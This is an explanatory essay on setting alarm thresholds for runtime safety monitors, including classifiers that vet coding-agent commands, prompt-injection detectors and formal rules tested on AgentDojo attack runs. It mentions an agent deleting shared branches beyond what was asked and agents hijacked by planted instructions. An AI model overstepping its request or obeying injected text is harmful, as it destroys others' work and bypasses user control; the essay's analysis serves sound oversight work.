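# Conservative and precise alarm thresholds in runtime safety monitors: what high recall costs in false alarms

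## What a runtime monitor does and what its threshold decides

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm when its data indicate that something dangerous is happening or about to happen. Engineers attach monitors to aircraft, robots, cars, hospital beds and, more recently, language models. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor uses noisy camera data about the vehicles' positions to estimate the probability that the plane will come closer to one of them than a fixed minimum distance. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the plane may abort the landing.

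Somebody has to choose that threshold. Setting it low makes the plane abort many landings that would have gone well, but raising it lets the plane continue some that end badly.

### A coding agent and its monitor

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Most of its commands are harmless, such as running a test or listing files, but a few can delete work that other people depend on or copy a password to the wrong machine. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them.

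Auto mode, the default setting since August 2026, leaves most of those decisions to a classifier, a second model that examines commands before they run. File reads and edits inside the project pass without a check, while shell commands, web requests and nearly everything else go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier is meant to catch cases like one in the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

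A monitor like this has three parts, and a designer can change any one of them and leave the others alone.

The monitor computes a danger score for each check, and here a higher score means more danger. Listing files might score 0.01 and deleting a shared branch 0.85. Auto mode's classifier answers only yes or no, but a language model assigns a probability to such an answer, so a score exists even if it isn't reported. Anthropic describes no numerical cut-off. It makes the classifier's quick first pass cautious by instructing it to "err on the side of blocking".

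The alarm threshold is the score at or above which the monitor raises an alarm. Researchers have studied the threshold much less than the score itself. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) examines monitors that reject the unreliable predictions of image classifiers, and points out that a good monitor with a poor threshold can still leave the system unsafe.

The response is what happens after the alarm. The mildest response is to record the alarm in a log. In auto mode, a blocked command goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is there. (Counting denials is a small step towards a monitor that carries information from one check to the next.) A separate probe, which scans web pages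 and files for planted instructions, only adds a warning to what the agent reads. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fallback for Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5, in which a biology request that triggers an alarm goes to a less capable model, Opus 5.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the monitor raises it. Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that this would be a serious problem in long tasks if every wrong block ended the session. Currently, a wrong block usually leads to only one retry.

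### The four outcomes of a check

Each command is either dangerous or harmless, and the monitor either raises an alarm or does not. The invented counts below describe 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, under one monitor with two different thresholds.

| Outcome | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command, alarm | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous command, no alarm (a miss) | 10 | 40 |
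| Harmless command, alarm (a false alarm) | 495 | 20 |
| Harmless command, no alarm | 9,405 | 9,880 |

Recall is the share of dangerous events that raise an alarm. At the threshold of 0.3, it is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, which here is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that were raised by dangerous events. The monitor raised 585 alarms, 90 of them for dangerous events, so precision is about 15%. At the threshold of 0.8, recall falls to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%, while precision rises to 75%.

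Recall divides the 90 caught commands by the number of dangerous commands, while precision divides them by the number of alarms. The owner of a production database wants to know how much danger gets past the monitor, which recall measures. A programmer who has just received an alarm wants to know whether to believe it, which depends on precision. A monitor that raised an alarm at every command would have 100% recall and 1% precision, while one that raised a single alarm all day, at an obviously catastrophic command, would have 100% precision and 1% recall. Precision can also be low when the false-positive rate is low. At the lower threshold, only 5% of harmless commands raise an alarm, but about 85% of alarms are wrong because harmless commands far outnumber dangerous ones.

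Published figures often supply only part of the table. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares the classifier with human testers on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped 143 of them, a recall of 14%, and auto mode stopped 937, a recall of 89%. Recall alone doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor raises, since one that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. The engineering account of auto mode gives both a false-positive rate and a recall for the full system, 0.4% on 10,000 real actions and 83% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Precision can't be calculated from these two rates alone, because it also depends on how common dangerous commands are in ordinary use.

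The number of alarms alone is even weaker evidence. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks, citing an analysis by the software company Gusto in which roughly 10% of sessions contained at least one denial. Although Gusto's engineers say the blocks they encountered made sense, the 10% figure would be the same if every denial had been a mistake.

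### One curve, many thresholds

Each threshold gives an operating point, which is a pair of recall and false-positive rate. The table shows two of these points. Plotting the points for every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A threshold above every score produces no alarms, so its point is in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. The invented monitor's curve passes through 60% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, then 90% recall at 5%. When the threshold is so low that every command raises an alarm, the point is in the top right corner, where both rates are 100%.

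Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along this curve. No threshold will give the invented monitor 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.2%. It would need a score that better separates dangerous commands from harmless ones, perhaps from a stronger model or different information. Such a score would move the whole curve towards the top left corner. If two monitors' curves cross, the better monitor depends on how many false alarms the users will accept.

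It is hard to tell from a single operating point whether a monitor has a different curve or only a different threshold. Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that saw the agent's commands but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the variants tested, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This version could have a worse curve, or a similar curve with a lower threshold. Finding out which would require error rates at several thresholds.

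### Why the area under the curve is not enough

Researchers usually summarize the curve with one number, the area under it (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure is as common in robotics as in work on language models. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robotic manipulation, notes that studies of failure detectors frequently report it.

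But a monitor runs at only one threshold at a time. Suppose the programmers will tolerate alarms on at most 2% of harmless commands. They will use only the leftmost 2% of the plot, which can contribute at most 0.02 to the area. Now suppose that 5% of harmless commands, such as database migrations and bulk renames, score higher than any dangerous command, and the rest score lower than every dangerous command. The curve runs flat along the bottom until it reaches 5%, then jumps to the top. Its area is 0.95, which would look excellent in a paper, but the monitor catches no dangerous commands at any threshold the programmers would tolerate.

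Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations. In one test, text returned by a tool carried hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which the hijack worked, at a threshold intended to allow 5% false alarms. Some of the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate may come from a difference in units, because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single runs of the agent, while the detection rate counts cases of up to ten runs each.

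Another of Gao's monitors, which flagged high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at a threshold meant for the same 5% false alarm rate. The threshold was higher than it needed to be, because Gao wanted a statistical guarantee and had only 69 independent harmless examples with which to set it. On the test data, it produced false alarms on just 0.7% of harmless requests. A lower threshold would have recovered some of the lost recall. The AUROC doesn't reflect this loss, because it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

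A monitor with a lower AUROC can perform better at a particular threshold. Gao retrained one monitor, optimizing its performance only at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for 10% false alarms, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms declined. This was an exploratory result on test data Gao had already inspected, and a similar attempt at 5% made recall much worse. The result shows that such a reversal can happen, but not that the method works. *TRUST* (2026) reports another reversal in breast-cancer screening, where the task is to dismiss healthy scans while catching nearly every cancer. On one of its datasets, the configuration with the lowest AUROC of five dismissed the most scans at both recall targets.

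Small changes to the threshold can also matter a lot. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors of jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a language model's restrictions. For several families of attack, recall changed sharply over a narrow range of false-positive rates.

In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), surveillance-video detectors set to catch 90% of anomalous frames raised a median of about 31,900 false alarms an hour. That median includes detectors tested on footage unlike their training data, where they did no better than chance. On familiar footage, the median was still about 26,400. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so the detectors raised false alarms on most frames.

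### A low threshold and a broad definition of danger

A conservative threshold is set low so that the monitor misses almost no danger, while a precise threshold is set higher so that most alarms are right. For the invented monitor, 0.3 is conservative and 0.8 is precise. According to Dang and colleagues, higher recall makes the system more conservative, and higher precision improves availability, the share of legitimate work that the system does without interference.

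Designers can also build the caution into the score. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never below that of an ideal monitor with the same observations. Their monitor uses a range of models of the system's behaviour and reports the highest risk that any of them implies. This raises scores more where the models disagree more, which changes the ranking of some events and produces a different curve. Raising every score by the same amount would be equivalent to lowering the threshold.

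The arithmetic so far assumed that somebody had already sorted the commands into dangerous and harmless, a division called the policy boundary. Auto mode comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, including overwriting shared history and switching off logging, plus a short list of exceptions. Users add their own. Vorwerck reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid recursive deletes outright, and that a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. A programmer at Nuro may be annoyed when the system blocks the deletion of a worthless temporary folder, but the block is correct under the rule, and adjusting the threshold won't prevent it from happening again.

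The same ambiguity exists in image recognition. Some researchers define a dangerous input as one unlike the training data, and others as one that the classifier gets wrong. If a monitor flags a strange image that the classifier labels correctly, the alarm is correct under the first definition and false under the second. Dang and colleagues used the second definition, partly because it is often unclear what "unlike the training data" means.

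If a monitor's policy is to block all biology, stopping a student's question about cell division is not a false alarm under that policy. A complaint about a blocked question is about the policy if a person applying the written rule perfectly would also have blocked it. Otherwise, the complaint is about the score or the threshold.

The test gives no clear answer for Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. It describes harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) as inside the boundary. It also describes a "safety margin" beyond them, made up of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. This margin could come from a conservative threshold, which would fit with Anthropic counting blocks there as false positives. It could also come from the written rules that the classifier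 learns from, if those were deliberately broad.

In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, retrained the classifier on new data, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. That reduction presumably combines the effects of a narrower definition and a classifier that makes finer distinctions. To separate the two effects, one could run the old and new classifiers on the same set of requests, labelled once under the old rules and once under the new.

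For the next version of the model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar figure for computer security, 60% fewer false positives. It attributes this "in part" to a policy change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write attacks that exploit them. Elsewhere it gives the figure as around 60% fewer interventions per session, which include correct alarms as well as false ones. Allowing a common kind of request would lower that count even if the classifier had become no better at telling attackers from defenders.

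## Why most alarms from a high-recall monitor are false

With its threshold at 0.3, the invented coding monitor caught 90% of dangerous commands at a false-positive rate of 5%. One command in 100 was dangerous, so about 15% of its alarms were correct. Suppose the programmers use it for safer work, where only one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 commands, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Precision falls from about 15% to 1.8% with the same monitor and threshold.

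### How the base rate limits precision

The base rate is the share of all events that are dangerous. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of events that raise a correct alarm. Multiplying the false-positive rate by the share of harmless events gives the share that raise a false one. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

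The same relation is easier to work with as a ratio:

correct alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-positive rate) × (dangerous events / harmless events)

A monitor affects the ratio of correct to false alarms only through its recall divided by its false-positive rate, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. For the hypothetical monitor, this is 90/5, or 18. With 999 harmless commands for every dangerous one, the monitor raises 18 correct alarms for every 999 false ones. For half of its alarms to be correct, its likelihood ratio would have to be 999.

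Anthropic reports 83% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate for auto mode, so the monitor is about 208 times as likely to block a dangerous command as a safe one. Whether a programmer should believe a block still depends on how often the agent does something dangerous. If one command in 100 is dangerous, about 68% of blocks are correct. That falls to 17% at one in 1,000 and 2% at one in 10,000, so the same monitor's alarms become less believable as the agent behaves better.

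The classic statement of this argument is Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which concerns software that searches network logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that produces a million log records a day. The site suffers about two attacks a day, and each affects around ten records, so about 20 records come from attacks. A detector that flagged all 20 and 0.1% of the harmless records would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

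Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for precision to reach two thirds. At that rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% only lowers precision from about 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks. The base-rate fallacy in the paper's title is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are.

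Axelsson assumed the base rate, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If attacks were ten times as common, more than 80% of alarms would still be false at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Why the last points of recall cost most

In practice the false-positive rate, which we have so far taken as given, rises with recall. A simple model shows how fast. Suppose that one event in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless events, a mean of 3 for dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The monitor then has an AUROC of 0.983, which is good by the usual standard.

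To catch 90% of dangerous events, the monitor needs a threshold of 1.72, which is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean score for dangerous events. About 4.3% of harmless events score above that threshold. The table repeats this calculation for four levels of recall and shows the number of alarms in 100,000 checks, where 100 of the checks are on dangerous events.

| Recall | Threshold | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
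|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 0.13% | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 90% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 90 | 4,280 | 2.1% |
| 95% | 1.36 | 8.8% | 95 | 8,760 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.67 | 25% | 99 | 25,000 | 0.4% |

Raising recall from 50% to 90% catches 40 more dangerous events and adds about 4,150 false alarms, or roughly 100 for each extra event caught. Going from 90% to 95% adds about 900 false alarms for each extra event caught, and going from 95% to 99% adds about 4,100.

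As recall rises, catching each additional dangerous event brings more false alarms, because the dangerous events still missed at 95% recall are the ones that look most harmless. Their scores fall where harmless events are common, so lowering the threshold from 1.36 to 0.67 catches only a few more dangerous events while flagging many more harmless ones.

The alarms added by lowering the threshold are worse than the monitor's precision suggests, because precision averages them with alarms on higher-scoring events. At a threshold of 0.67, which gives 99% recall, about one alarm in 250 is correct. But among events that score exactly 0.67, which a slightly higher threshold would have let through, only about one in 12,000 is dangerous. Among events that score exactly 3, one in 12 is dangerous.

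Real scores don't follow exact normal curves, and the departures can greatly increase the false-positive rate at high recall. Suppose that 2% of dangerous events are so well disguised that their scores look exactly like those of harmless events. The AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.973. But to reach 99% recall, the monitor now has to catch about half of the disguised events, because the others make up only 98% of dangerous events. Since the disguised events score like harmless ones, catching about half of them means raising an alarm on about half of harmless events too. The false-positive rate at 99% recall rises from 25% to about 55%.

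A score with better separation would reduce false alarms, but for half of the alarms to be correct at 99% recall, the means of the two distributions would have to be about 5.4 standard deviations apart instead of 3.

### A monitor tested where most runs fail

A published precision figure depends on the base rate in the test set, which can be very different from the base rate where the monitor is used. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to predict when an AI agent will fail at its task, though such a failure need not be dangerous. From recorded runs, they made a small map of the agent's activities, such as searching, editing and executing code, and of which activity follows which. The simplest version of the monitor raises an alarm when the cycle rate, a measure of how much the agent loops, exceeds a threshold.

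On runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that tries to fix reported software problems, the highest of four thresholds gave 100% precision and 11.3% recall, and the lowest gave 86.4% precision and 85.2% recall. Moving from the highest to the lowest gained 74 points of recall and lost 14 points of precision, which appears to be a much smaller loss for the recall gained than in the table above.

However, 84.3% of the runs had failed, so raising an alarm on every run would have given 84.3% precision and 100% recall.

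Cho and colleagues don't give false-positive rates for these thresholds, but we can calculate them from the published numbers. They set aside 400 of their 2,000 runs for testing. The 84.3% failure rate seems to refer to those 400, since the rate across all 2,000 was 83.3%. That would mean 337 failed runs and 63 successful ones, and these counts reproduce all four published pairs of precision and recall. The last column below is calculated with the same recall and false-positive rate, but for a setting where one run in 100 fails.

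| Cycle-rate threshold | Recall | Precision in the test | False alarms on 63 successful runs | Precision if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0 | anywhere from 2% to 100% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 6 (10%) | 4.0% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 23 (37%) | 1.8% |
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 45 (71%) | 1.2% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor flags 85% of failing runs and 71% of successful ones, so an alarm is only weak evidence of failure. In the setting with rare failures, almost 99% of alarms would be false. Cho and colleagues consider this threshold suitable for alerting a human operator, but this is reasonable only where most runs fail.

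At the highest threshold, precision was 100% because the monitor raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 4.6% would have a 1 in 20 chance of also raising none. At that rate, precision would be about 2% in the setting where failures are rare. Estimating the false-positive rate more precisely would take many more successful runs, because only those can produce false alarms.

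This recalculation assumes that successful runs look the same in both settings and that failed runs do too, which may not be true. An agent that nearly always succeeds presumably spends less time in loops, which would reduce false alarms, but its few failures might be harder to spot. In the SWE-agent data, failed runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, so the cycle rate provides some information about whether a run fails.

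A second version of the monitor also takes into account how many different activities the agent has gone through. Its precision was 85.9% on SWE-agent and 16.0% on SWE-smith, another collection of coding runs. Nearly all of this difference came from the base rate, the share of runs in each dataset that had failed. On SWE-agent, the monitor's alarms were only 1.02 times as likely to be correct as alarms raised on randomly chosen runs, and on SWE-smith they were no more likely to be correct.

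Cho and colleagues acknowledge the problem for SWE-agent. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while their monitor scored 0.904. They therefore also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. It was 0.66 after a quarter of a run, so the early signal is real but weak.

### False alarms per check, per session and per day

Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, which sounds like very little. But a programmer experiences whole sessions, and a session contains many commands.

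Let *a* be the chance that the monitor raises a false alarm on one harmless check. The chance that it stays silent is 1 − *a*. If the errors are independent, the chance that it stays silent for *n* checks is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

For 100 commands at 0.4% each, that is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. For 500 commands it is 87%.

If a company's programmers run 250 such sessions a day, with 100 checked commands in each and one command in 1,000 dangerous, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms a day. It also catches about 21 of the 25 dangerous commands, so roughly five out of six alarms are false. The same false alarm rate can therefore be stated as 0.4% per check, 33% per harmless session, 100 per day, or five sixths of all alarms. Two monitors' rates are comparable only if they use the same unit.

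The two-curve monitor does much worse over a long session. With its threshold at 3, it misses half the danger and still interrupts 13% of harmless 100-check sessions. At 90% recall, it interrupts 99% of them. To interrupt only 5%, its false-positive rate per check would have to be about 0.05%, which lowers recall to 39%.

Repeated checks can also raise recall. If an attack takes five commands and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it catches at least one 97% of the time. This doesn't help when a single command does the damage, such as one that deletes a shared branch.

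The independence assumption is probably wrong in most real systems. A programmer who is migrating a database issues many commands that look dangerous for the same reason, so a monitor that wrongly blocks one is likely to block the next. Suppose that 2% of sessions involve work like this, and that the monitor blocks 20% of the harmless commands in those sessions and none in other sessions. The false alarm rate per check is still 0.4%, but only 2% of sessions contain a false alarm instead of 33%, and each of those sessions contains about 20.

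Most programmers would be happy with this monitor, but a few would find it unusable. Its false alarms would also trigger auto mode's rule that stops the agent after three denials in a row. Three wrong denials in a row would occur in almost half of the migration sessions, compared with fewer than one session in 100,000 if errors were independent.

If a monitor checks 100 harmless commands per session and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the share of sessions with a false alarm depends on how the false alarms cluster. It can be as low as 0.4%, if the monitor blocks every command in a few sessions and none in the rest, or as high as 40%, if no session has more than one false alarm. If the errors are independent, it is about 33%. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of false alarms per day. An error rate measured on commands picked at random from many sessions can't show where a monitor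 falls in this range, which is one reason to calibrate thresholds on whole episodes (complete tasks, sessions or conversations).

Correct alarms cluster too, so precision can be lower when counted by session than by alarm. When Axelsson's detector reaches a precision of two thirds, it raises 20 correct alarms and 10 false ones a day, but the correct alarms come from only two attacks. If each false alarm falls in a different user's session, a security officer who investigates every flagged session would find an attack in two out of 12, a precision of 17%.

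A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless events evaluators count. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests guards that stop agents from acting on outdated information. After an agent reads a database record and plans a change, another program may alter the record before the agent writes to it. One guard blocks the write if the record's version number has changed, even if the only change was to an audit field unrelated to safety. In the main test, this guard let no unsafe writes through but blocked 1,280 safe ones. Those were 80% of the safe writes that coincided with a change somewhere in the system, or 36% of all attempts.

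In a second test, 16 other programs altered records while the agents were planning. Although the guard did not change, its wrong blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless alterations rose from 10% to 70%.

A designer can also lower the false-positive rate without preventing any false alarms, by having the monitor check more harmless events that never raise an alarm, such as file listings. If file listings make up half of the checked commands, including them halves the false-positive rate, but programmers still receive the same alarms.

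### Where the 29.3% figure comes from

In their review of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues mention that formal monitors catch most attacks in recorded agent runs but also fire on 29.3% of benign runs. That rate isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 0.4%, which is measured per command rather than per run. If errors were independent, auto mode would have the same 29.3% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a session of about 87 harmless commands.

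*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the result. Its monitor has five rules, written in a logic for describing the order of events. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. A monitor like this has no score or threshold, so it has only one operating point.

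The researchers applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel booking while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. For the language model GPT-4o, the monitor fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%. It also fired on 36 of 123 runs without an attack, or 29.3%. With so few benign runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from 22.0% to 37.8%. The researchers did not rerun the agents with the monitor on, so the 29.3% measures how often it would have intervened, not how many tasks would have failed as a result.

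The monitor fired so often because the recordings contain no approvals. An AgentDojo user writes only one message, at the start, so they have no chance to approve an action later. Every action of a risky kind therefore breaks a rule, including the payments and emails the user asked for. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have produced the same alarms.

The results for different kinds of task support this. In banking, where the job is to pay people, the monitor fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. In travel booking, which rarely involves sending money or data, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. Across the 22 models in the benchmark, the monitor fired on between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs. That share ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% depending on how the monitor sorted tools into risky kinds.

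So the 29.3% mostly measures how often AgentDojo's ordinary tasks call for risky-looking actions. It is weak evidence about formal monitors in general, which could do better where users do give approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found such a setting in τ-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must ask for confirmation before they change anything. Of its 1,980 recorded runs, 52.5% contained an explicit approval before the change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so nobody knows how the rules would perform there.

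Kekatos and colleagues say that a 29.3% rate is not deployable for blocking actions, and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review. Human review would work only where attacks are common. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, so if one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, reviewers would read about 420 runs for each attack they found. This problem doesn't show up on AgentDojo, because 98% of the benchmark's runs contain an attempted attack. Precision calculated on it would be 98%, the same as for a monitor that fired on every run.

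For banking, replacing "no transfers without approval" with a more specific rule worked better. The new rule fires only when the money goes to someone who hasn't appeared in the account's records. The transfer rule's detection rate fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, while the share of benign runs on which it fired fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. Randomly discarding the original rule's alarms until it fired on 24% of benign runs would have cut detection to 43%, so the account records supplied useful information.

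GPT-4o had only 25 benign banking runs, so that improvement amounts to five runs. On 700 benign banking runs from all the models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms. It couldn't have added any, since it fires only where the old rule also fires. The new rule's likelihood ratio is 2.9, up from 1.8. With one attack in 1,000 runs, more than 99% of its alarms would still be false.

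## The argument for a conservative threshold, premise by premise

Designers may choose a low threshold even when they know most alarms will be false, because missing a dangerous command can do far more harm than blocking a safe one. If a monitor wrongly blocks a coding agent's command, the programmer loses a minute and can run it later, but if the monitor misses a command that deletes the only copy of a customer database, nobody can recover the data. If preventing that loss matters more than saving a thousand minutes, the monitor is worth using even if it raises 999 false alarms for every correct one.

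Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022), in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, apply the argument to a classifier that looks for hacking on a car's internal network, where an intruder could trigger the brakes or turn off the engine. They assume that only misses directly cause accidents, while false alarms mostly reduce availability. Doctors reason similarly. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when the patient probably has something else, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy because it is so toxic.

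### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an event is dangerous, given everything the monitor has observed. Let C_miss be the cost of missing a dangerous event and C_false the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

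*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the monitor should raise an alarm when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the monitor should raise an alarm once the probability of danger reaches 1%.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule in the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that a classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.

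### A thousand to one

Suppose that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and that one event in 1,000 is dangerous. The rule puts the threshold at 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. With no evidence about a particular event, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.1%. This is above the threshold, so the monitor should raise an alarm.

Always raising an alarm and never raising one are almost equally harmful. Over 100,000 events, the first does as much harm as 99,900 false alarms, and the second as much as 100,000. If a miss were only as bad as 998 false alarms, never raising an alarm would do less harm.

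The algebra is correct, but the example shows that "alarm at slight suspicion" means little without a base rate. The threshold here is so low that a monitor would reach it without any suspicion.

A monitor that examines events should still raise no alarm on most of them, because most look safer than average. In the earlier model with two normal curves of scores, the rule puts the threshold at a score of 1.50 when a miss counts as 1,000 false alarms. This gives 93% recall and about 6,700 false alarms in 100,000 checks. Misses and false alarms together are then equivalent to about 13,400 false alarms, compared with roughly 100,000 for either policy that ignores the scores. Lowering the threshold until recall reaches 99% would nearly double the total, to 26,000. To justify 99% recall with this monitor, a miss would have to count as about 12,000 false alarms.

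The example also gives reason to doubt the estimated losses. If a false alarm permanently blocks a command, the loss is the command's value, which here is 1. The expected harm of an average command is also 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so anyone who believed these numbers and had no monitor would have no reason to run the agent. People who do run agents presumably think dangerous commands are rarer or less harmful than this.

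They could also think that a false alarm is a small burden compared with the value of the command, for instance because the user only has to click "approve". Raising an alarm on every command would then be acceptable in theory, and Claude Code did something close to this when it asked for permission each time.

Doctors can also order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the higher one, and tests if it is in between. More information is most useful when alarm and silence have almost the same expected loss, so the average event in this example is a good candidate for a second check.

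The rule itself is hard to dispute. Whether it supports a conservative threshold in practice depends on four premises.

### Premise 1: the costs are known and fixed

Doctors have had about fifty years to put numbers into the rule, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that they still don't agree on how to determine the treatment threshold, which varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight the clinician and patient give to each risk. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes the same difficulty in machine learning. The cost of an error differs from one example to the next, so a designer has to estimate costs as well as probabilities. For example, missing the deletion of a customer database does more harm than missing the deletion of a scratch folder.

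The estimate makes a large difference. The table shows the best operating point in the two-curve model for three different costs of a miss.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Alarm when the chance of danger exceeds | Recall | False alarms in 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 77% | 1,170 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 93% | 6,670 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 23,200 |

Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how much harm a catastrophe would do. Some would call the harm infinite, in which case the threshold falls to zero and the monitor raises an alarm at everything. This amounts to not running the system. That may be the right decision for some systems, but it doesn't help us choose a threshold, because the answer would be the same however good the monitor is.

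According to Gharib and colleagues, safety standards for industrial equipment, railways and cars set an acceptable level of risk and require the system to stay below it. This avoids putting a price on catastrophe. The researchers used the scale for systems that act only on demand and arrived at a level of roughly 0.01 for the car's intrusion detector, which means it may fail about once in every 100 times it is needed. A designer can then pick the highest threshold that meets the target.

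This is a sensible way to proceed, but every threshold still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A designer who requires 99% recall in the two-curve model is treating one miss as being as bad as about 12,000 false alarms, and might not agree with that ratio if it were stated explicitly. The standards usually set the level for a whole function, not for one component. If backups or access controls would stop half of the dangerous commands that the monitor misses, the monitor can miss twice as many for the same overall risk.

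Defenders of a low threshold can answer that not knowing how bad a miss would be is a reason for more caution. The rule uses the expected loss from a miss, and a small chance of an enormous loss can make up most of that figure. If a miss is most likely as bad as 100 false alarms but has a 1% chance of being as bad as a million, its expected loss equals that of about 10,100 false alarms. This is a good reply if the defenders also apply it to false alarms, which can have rare and terrible consequences too.

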